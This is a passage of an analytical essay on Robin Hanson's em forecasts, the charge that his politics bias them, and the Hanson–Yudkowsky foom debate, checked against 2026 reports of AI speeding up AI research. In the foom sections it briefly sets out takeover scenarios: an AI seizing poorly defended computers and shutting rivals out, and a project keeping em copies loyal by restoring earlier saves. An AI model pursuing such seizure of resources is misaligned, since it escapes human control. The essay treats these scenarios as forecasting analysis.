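This is his old point about the limits of social science, and it applies well to the word "efficient". Economists usually measure efficiency by what people would pay, so the wishes of people with more money count for more. An institution can be efficient in that sense and still serve ends that most people reject. This gives people some reason to doubt that such evaluations are neutral, and Hanson told Fitch he knew that most people have trouble seeing them that way.

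Other parts of the review are unfair. Danaylov says that humanity in the book has either starved to extinction or become "a tool of our tools", but Hanson forecasts starvation only for people without assets or help. Danaylov also repeats Hanson's remark that the Third Reich would be a democracy by now, this time as an example of the "utterly horrendous things" that Hanson says with a smile. He no longer allows that Hanson said it in the heat of argument. He still gives no context, so the remark is poor evidence of Hanson's politics.

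Thirteen years later, in his Lifeboat Foundation note, Danaylov asks what happens "when an economist starts designing a future society". He drops collective punishment from his list and calls the other details ethical and political decisions "wearing the costume of impartial analysis". They are ethical and political decisions, but in the published book Hanson expects ems to make most of them. By calling this "designing", Danaylov assumes that Hanson is making the decisions himself, which is the point in dispute.

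### Do the forecasts follow Hanson's politics?

There is more support for the bias claim than Hanson admits in his reply. Wescott (2016) writes in *Is This Economist Too Far Ahead of His Time?*, a Chronicle of Higher Education profile, that Hanson "leans libertarian", like much of his department. Hanson has also proposed private law for people living now. Under the proposal in *Minimal Private Law* (Hanson, 1996), everyone would choose a "law agent", and disputes would go to an arbitrator whom the two sides or their agents had agreed on in advance. If two people had no arbitrator in common, no law would apply between them. The only penalty for ignoring a ruling would be that other people shunned you.

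*Privatizing Crime Detecting & Enforcing*, a set of Hanson's lecture slides, is less radical, since the state would still define crimes and run the courts. Instead of investigating, it would pay a bounty to the first private hunter who proved a case. Everyone would have to carry insurance against fines. If one thief in ten were caught, courts could set the fine at ten times what they would charge if every thief were caught, so that theft would still be unprofitable. The thief's insurer would pay the fine, so it would want to keep its clients honest. It could offer lower premiums to clients who accepted monitoring, a curfew, harsher punishment or shared liability with friends.

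Private detection, private punishment and shared liability were all on Danaylov's list. Someone who thinks an institution works well has reason both to recommend it today and to expect competitive societies to adopt it, so the overlap doesn't prove bias. Shared liability also makes particular sense for ems. Fitch raised the case of a temporary copy, near its end, who secretly breaks the law to help the em it came from. Punishing that copy would deter nobody, but fining its clan would give the other members a reason to prevent the crime.

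Some of Hanson's forecasts also go against libertarian taste, which suggests he isn't just describing the future a libertarian would want. He thinks strong central rulers would be more feasible among ems, because a ruler could run faster than everyone else and fill sensitive posts with copies. He expects ems to value hierarchy and religion more than people do now, and he lists likely market failures, including ems who run too fast.

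Bias is more likely to have entered through two assumptions. One is the lightly regulated economy he starts from, a choice he described to Fitch as looking for the keys under the lamppost. The freedom of em markets is therefore mostly a starting assumption. The other is that competition will favour more efficient institutions, which turns his opinions about what is efficient into forecasts. For example, he thinks ems may adopt prediction markets, his own speciality. Companies already compete hard, yet most still don't use these markets to make decisions. Hanson can answer that competition among ems would be fiercer, but that alone wouldn't show that they would choose the institutions he favours.

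Reviewers disagree. The political scientist Paul Musgrave (2016), in *Robin Hanson, The Age of Em*, treats the book as serious social science. He thinks Hanson is betting that theories about people and institutions hold almost anywhere, so that markets in the Klingon Empire would work like those of Babylon. His main criticism is that Hanson is too optimistic. Ems who care about status, clan loyalty and property would have plenty to fight over, but the book's longest passage on war is two and a half pages. War could create central authorities with the power to coerce, and Hanson would then need a theory of the state to replace what Musgrave calls his "anarcho-libertarian" one. That label doesn't account for the strong rulers in Hanson's scenario, but the criticism is a good test for bias because other social scientists can check it whatever their moral views.

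A reviewer for Washington Monthly found the book useful in a way Hanson had not intended, because it widened his sense of which futures are possible, as good science fiction does. He also thought Hanson had left unresolved whether ems are free agents or slaves. In the summaries, Hanson says that em slavery is possible but that low wages would remove most of the profit from it. This is a forecast of how common slavery would be, and it leaves open how free the other ems are. His private law depends on their freedom, since a contract gives an em little protection if its owner can erase it.

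## Why did Hanson expect slow AI progress and no foom, and how has that held up?

Hanson's em economy assumes that brain emulations arrive before any other machine able to do most human jobs. He expected this because he believed ordinary AI research was centuries away from human ability, and he doubted that a single project could reach it in one burst. Neither argument appears in Danaylov's episode notes, but Hanson made both elsewhere in the years around the interviews.

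### Counting the distance covered

In *AI Progress Estimate*, Hanson describes attending a 2012 conference on probability in AI, some twenty years after his own work in the field. He guessed that in that time the field had come 5 to 10 percent of the way from its starting point to human ability, with no noticeable acceleration. The few other veterans he asked there roughly agreed.

If a field covers 5 percent of the distance to human-level ability in 20 years, the whole distance takes 20 / 0.05 = 400 years. At 10 percent, it takes 200. Twenty of those years had already passed, leaving 380 or 180, so Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away at current rates of progress. Over the next five years, he asked other researchers the same question as he met them.

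| Year | Expert and field | Share covered in 20 years | Change of pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Hanson and colleagues, probability | 5–10% | None |
| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell, reasoning by analogy | 5% | None |
| 2012 | Murray Shanahan, knowledge representation | 10% | None |
| 2013 | Wendy Hall, computer-assisted training | Under 1% | Not given |
| 2013 | Claire Cardie, natural language | 20% | Not given |
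| 2013 | Boi Faltings, constraint satisfaction | Already past human level | Not given |
| 2014 | Aaron Dollar, robotic grasping | Under 1% | Faster |
| 2014 | Timothy Meese, early vision | 5% | Slower |
| 2015 | Francesca Rossi, constraint reasoning | 10% | Slower |
| 2015 | David Kelley, big data analysis | 5% | Faster in the last 2–3 years |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz, language | 10% | Faster in the last 5 years |
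| 2016 | Jeff Legault, robotics | 5% | Faster in the last 5 years |
| 2017 | Thore Husfeldt, explanations people can understand | Under 0.5% | Not given |

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson used the answers he had by then to estimate that it would take two to four centuries for half of AI's subfields to reach human level. A broadly capable AI would take longer, because it would need most of them. He thought ems were about a century away at most, so on these figures they would arrive well before broadly capable AI.

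The experts' estimates of how far their fields had come are less reliable than the arithmetic based on them. Faltings said computers had surpassed people at constraint satisfaction (finding values that meet a set of conditions, as in timetabling) twenty years earlier. Kautz said they had matched people by then and surpassed them since. Rossi, in nearly the same field, said her field had covered 10 percent of the distance to human ability. Nobody has a unit for that distance, so experts can disagree this widely about similar programs.

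The answers about pace are a bigger problem for Hanson's extrapolation. Nobody reported a speed-up in 2012 or 2013, but all three people who mentioned pace from mid-2015 onwards said progress had sped up in the previous few years. Deep learning, which trains large networks of simple units on a lot of data, was taking over the field at the time. Extrapolating from the average pace over twenty years gives little weight to a recent speed-up. Suppose a field covered 5 percent of the distance in 20 years and its pace then doubled every ten years. It would cover the rest in about 48 years, compared with 380 at a constant pace.

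In AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI*, the same method gives 372 years until human-level AI from Hanson's informal answers, but 36 from a larger 2016 survey of AI experts. The answers of respondents with at least twenty years in their subfield implied 142 years. Hanson trusts experienced researchers most because, as he explains in AI Impacts' 2019 *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, they know how many simplifying assumptions lie behind an impressive demonstration. Their experience seems to have misled them on this question.

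### What the odds of 1 in 1,000 measure

The 1 in 1,000 odds that Danaylov, writing as Socrates, attributed to Hanson seem to come from a narrower estimate in *The Age of Em*, where Hanson puts the chance of events unfolding exactly as he describes at much less than one in a thousand. He also expects his analysis to be a useful guide to at least 10 percent of future situations, and at least 30 percent if his main assumptions hold.

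### The argument over foom

A slow average pace doesn't rule out a sudden jump, and Yudkowsky expected one. He makes his case in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

Yudkowsky began his argument with natural selection, which takes hundreds of thousands of years to produce a complex new adaptation. People design complex machines far faster because they can reason about a design without building and testing every variant. An observer who had seen only evolution would have found that speed absurd. Evolution rarely improved its own workings, since a change that sped up later evolution also had to help its carriers within a generation or two. An AI that designs AI would have no such limit. Each improvement would make it better at finding the next, which Yudkowsky thought could carry one project far past everyone else. The AI might also seize poorly defended computers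 on the internet and then keep rivals off them.

Hanson compared this with an imaginary company, UberTool, that secretly uses its own tools to improve its tools until it can take over most industries. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build better computer tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Engelbart had the main ideas right, but Hanson argues that useful tools also require thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

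He developed the point six months before his last interview with Danaylov. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Robin Hanson, April 20, 2016* (2016), he thinks the brain has many different modules, so improving one helps the whole only a little. Inventions also tend to bring gains within one industry. Google's software gave it a large lead in its own business, but a small one relative to the world economy. Early humans gained a decisive lead over other species, which could neither copy them nor trade with them. Farmers and industrialists had neighbours who could do both, and Hanson expects AI developers will too.

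Lumpiness, the degree to which progress comes in a few large steps, also affects how much to worry that human-level AI will arrive next year. Hanson gave AI Impacts an example in which the average wait is 200 years. If human-level AI depends on one breakthrough that could come at any time, the chance of it arriving next year is half a percent. If it depends on many small advances, the wait will be 200 years, give or take perhaps 10 percent, so it won't arrive next year. He thinks most technology fits the second case. The best locomotives, for example, improved fairly smoothly from about 1800.

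Engelbart is a weak precedent because his tools helped people think but didn't think for them. Open Philanthropy's staff raised a better objection, suggesting that a few learning methods might be enough if an AI could use them to acquire complicated, specialised abilities for itself. Hanson's evidence that the brain is complicated does little to counter this, since simple learning rules can produce complicated results.

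### Could ems cause a sudden takeoff?

Yudkowsky saw ems as people in silicon and didn't think they would set off the kind of loop he had in mind. Carl Shulman, who wrote guest posts for the debate, thought they might. He argued that once a project can run an em of one of its own engineers for less than an engineer's salary, it can add engineers by adding computers instead of recruiting people.

Shulman's model uses *s* for the knowledge gained so far, in researcher-years, *h* for the project's hardware, and *e* for the number of em researchers that each unit of hardware can run. Knowledge grows at the rate

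ds/dt = h × e

and *e* rises as *s* rises, because better software lets the same computers run more researchers. If *e* rises in proportion to *s*, knowledge doubles at regular intervals, and ten times the hardware makes it double ten times as fast. If *e* rises more slowly than that, the doublings take longer and longer.

To illustrate the argument with invented numbers, suppose a thousand researchers spend ten years developing the first affordable em, for a total of 10,000 researcher-years. If a government then gives the project enough computers to run a million copies of its best engineers at ordinary human speed, the copies will do another 10,000 researcher-years of work every four days. Shulman expected governments to seize any such project they knew about. A secret project could pay for hardware by selling music, games and books that its ems made. A project could keep its copies loyal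 by repeatedly restoring them to earlier saved versions.

Hanson replied that he could see few different ways to emulate a brain, so the nearest rival would be no more than about a year behind. The leader would also find the income from selling ems hard to resist, even if sales helped competitors copy it. A project that kept an em for its own research would give up the rent it could have charged, and rivals with money could pay for research too. He doubted that copies of one person would stay united ("Ever watch twins fight") and thought Shulman's talk of one power disarming the rest sounded paranoid.

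The point about rent is sound economics, but it misses part of Shulman's case. A project that alone knows how to run cheap ems gets far more research for its money than rivals do, and renting ems out could reveal its method. A year is also a long lead in Hanson's own scenario, where the economy eventually doubles every month. His stronger reply is about diminishing returns. He expected large savings in the cost of ems at first, with further savings much harder to find, and a million engineers achieve little once they run out of improvements they can find.

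### How fast has AI moved?

People can test the prediction from Hanson's method without waiting for human-level AI. At 5 to 10 percent every 20 years, between 2012 and 2026 a typical field should have covered another 3.5 to 7 percent of the distance to human-level ability. The demonstration that impressed him most in 2012 was a program that wrote sentences about simple videos, and human judges rated 27 percent of its sentences true. Current models describe videos routinely and can solve most of the letter puzzles that Mitchell used to study analogy.

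Even people who expected rapid progress guessed too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would reach 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94 percent by that September. In December 2024, over 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of math questions. Their median answer was about 2054. Todd says AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026.

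Todd admits a mistake that is also relevant to Hanson's calculation. AI benchmark scores tend to follow curves on which a rise from 2 to 4 percent represents as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20 percent. If Hanson's percentages behave the same way, a field at 5 percent is between four and five doublings from 100 percent, even if it seems to have made little progress.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that an AI able to replace a company's whole staff of AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. They see a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their record is a reason for caution, because less than three months earlier even the most aggressive version of their model gave the speed-up they now think has happened less than a 4 percent chance. But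 even if AI arrives a century later than they forecast, the earliest date from Hanson's calculation, 2192, would still be much too late.

Hanson has a reasonable defence. In 2019 he wanted researchers to measure AI progress by tracking the automation of US jobs, and Todd sees no large effect of AI on employment or GDP so far.

### Which route came first?

Ordinary AI has pulled far ahead of brain emulation, but by a route outside Hanson's two options of working out how a mind functions or copying a brain. Language model developers trained general-purpose networks on a vast amount of human writing until the networks could produce similar text, then trained them further on particular tasks. Like someone making an em, they copied human abilities without fully understanding them, but they worked from people's writing instead of their neural connections.

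Brain emulation research is still limited to small animals and pieces of larger brains. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons. Philip Shiu and colleagues used it to build a simple computer model that predicted fairly well which neurons take part in feeding and grooming. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as the fly's, and a wiring map doesn't show how each cell changes during learning.

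Much of Hanson's argument about wages also applies to trained AI models, since an owner can copy one as easily as a brain emulation. His forecasts about clans, religion and retirement are harder to apply to them, because he derives those forecasts from human psychology.

### Is one developer pulling away?

A mild version of Yudkowsky's loop now exists. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks studying how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic, an AI company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast.

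For all developers together, METR's figure is 1.4. If both rates held for a year, Anthropic would advance half a year further than the field as a whole, measured at the earlier pace of progress. METR says the gap may have less dramatic explanations, such as earlier scores understating what Anthropic's models could do. The leading companies' released models also remain close. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #195* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on one broad index and trailed it by three points on another. Those indexes can't compare unreleased models.

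Companies are trying to stop the leaks that Hanson's argument relies on. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it could help other developers. Lifland and colleagues doubt that secrecy will work, because they think China could probably steal the training recipe for an AI that replaces human researchers, and perhaps the model itself.

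So far the evidence on foom favours Hanson. Doubling the speed of research is far less than a jump within days, and Anthropic's main rival has kept up. His view of intelligence as a collection of special-purpose tools has held up less well, because the same general training methods now produce models that write software, prove theorems and describe videos. This result is closer to what Open Philanthropy suggested in 2016.

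Foom was also a forecast about AI that does research without people, which nobody has yet. Cotra calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Diminishing returns could prevent that, but Mowshowitz's summary of the METR study, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), lists as one of the main conclusions that METR saw no strong sign of them. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, another name for Yudkowsky's loop.) If AI takes over the research, a lead of a few months could matter much more than it does now, for the reason Shulman gave.

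### What Hanson says now

About ten years after the book appeared, Hanson told the podcast host Geoff Nielsen that he feared, and maybe even expected, that the em future would take longer to arrive than he had hoped. He is leaning toward a later date for ems while most forecasters are moving their dates for other AI earlier. He still sees a "substantial chance" that ems will be the first human-level AI, and gives the scenario in the book at least a 1 percent chance. The 1 percent is easy to accept, but the "substantial chance" is much harder to defend unless progress with current methods stalls or governments stop it.

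Hanson still doubts that one small group will take everything. When Nielsen wondered whether AI might be good for only six men in the United States and two in China, Hanson compared that with the share of people who benefited from earlier transitions. Perhaps a tenth of early humans belonged to the line that took off. When farming reached a new region, about half the farmers were locals who had taken it up, and industry spread from northern Europe to most of the world. He called six people out of eight billion "just crazy small". But those transitions took centuries or longer, which gave outsiders time to join in. If AI research speeds up as much in the next year as Cotra's extrapolation implies, outsiders will have far less time.
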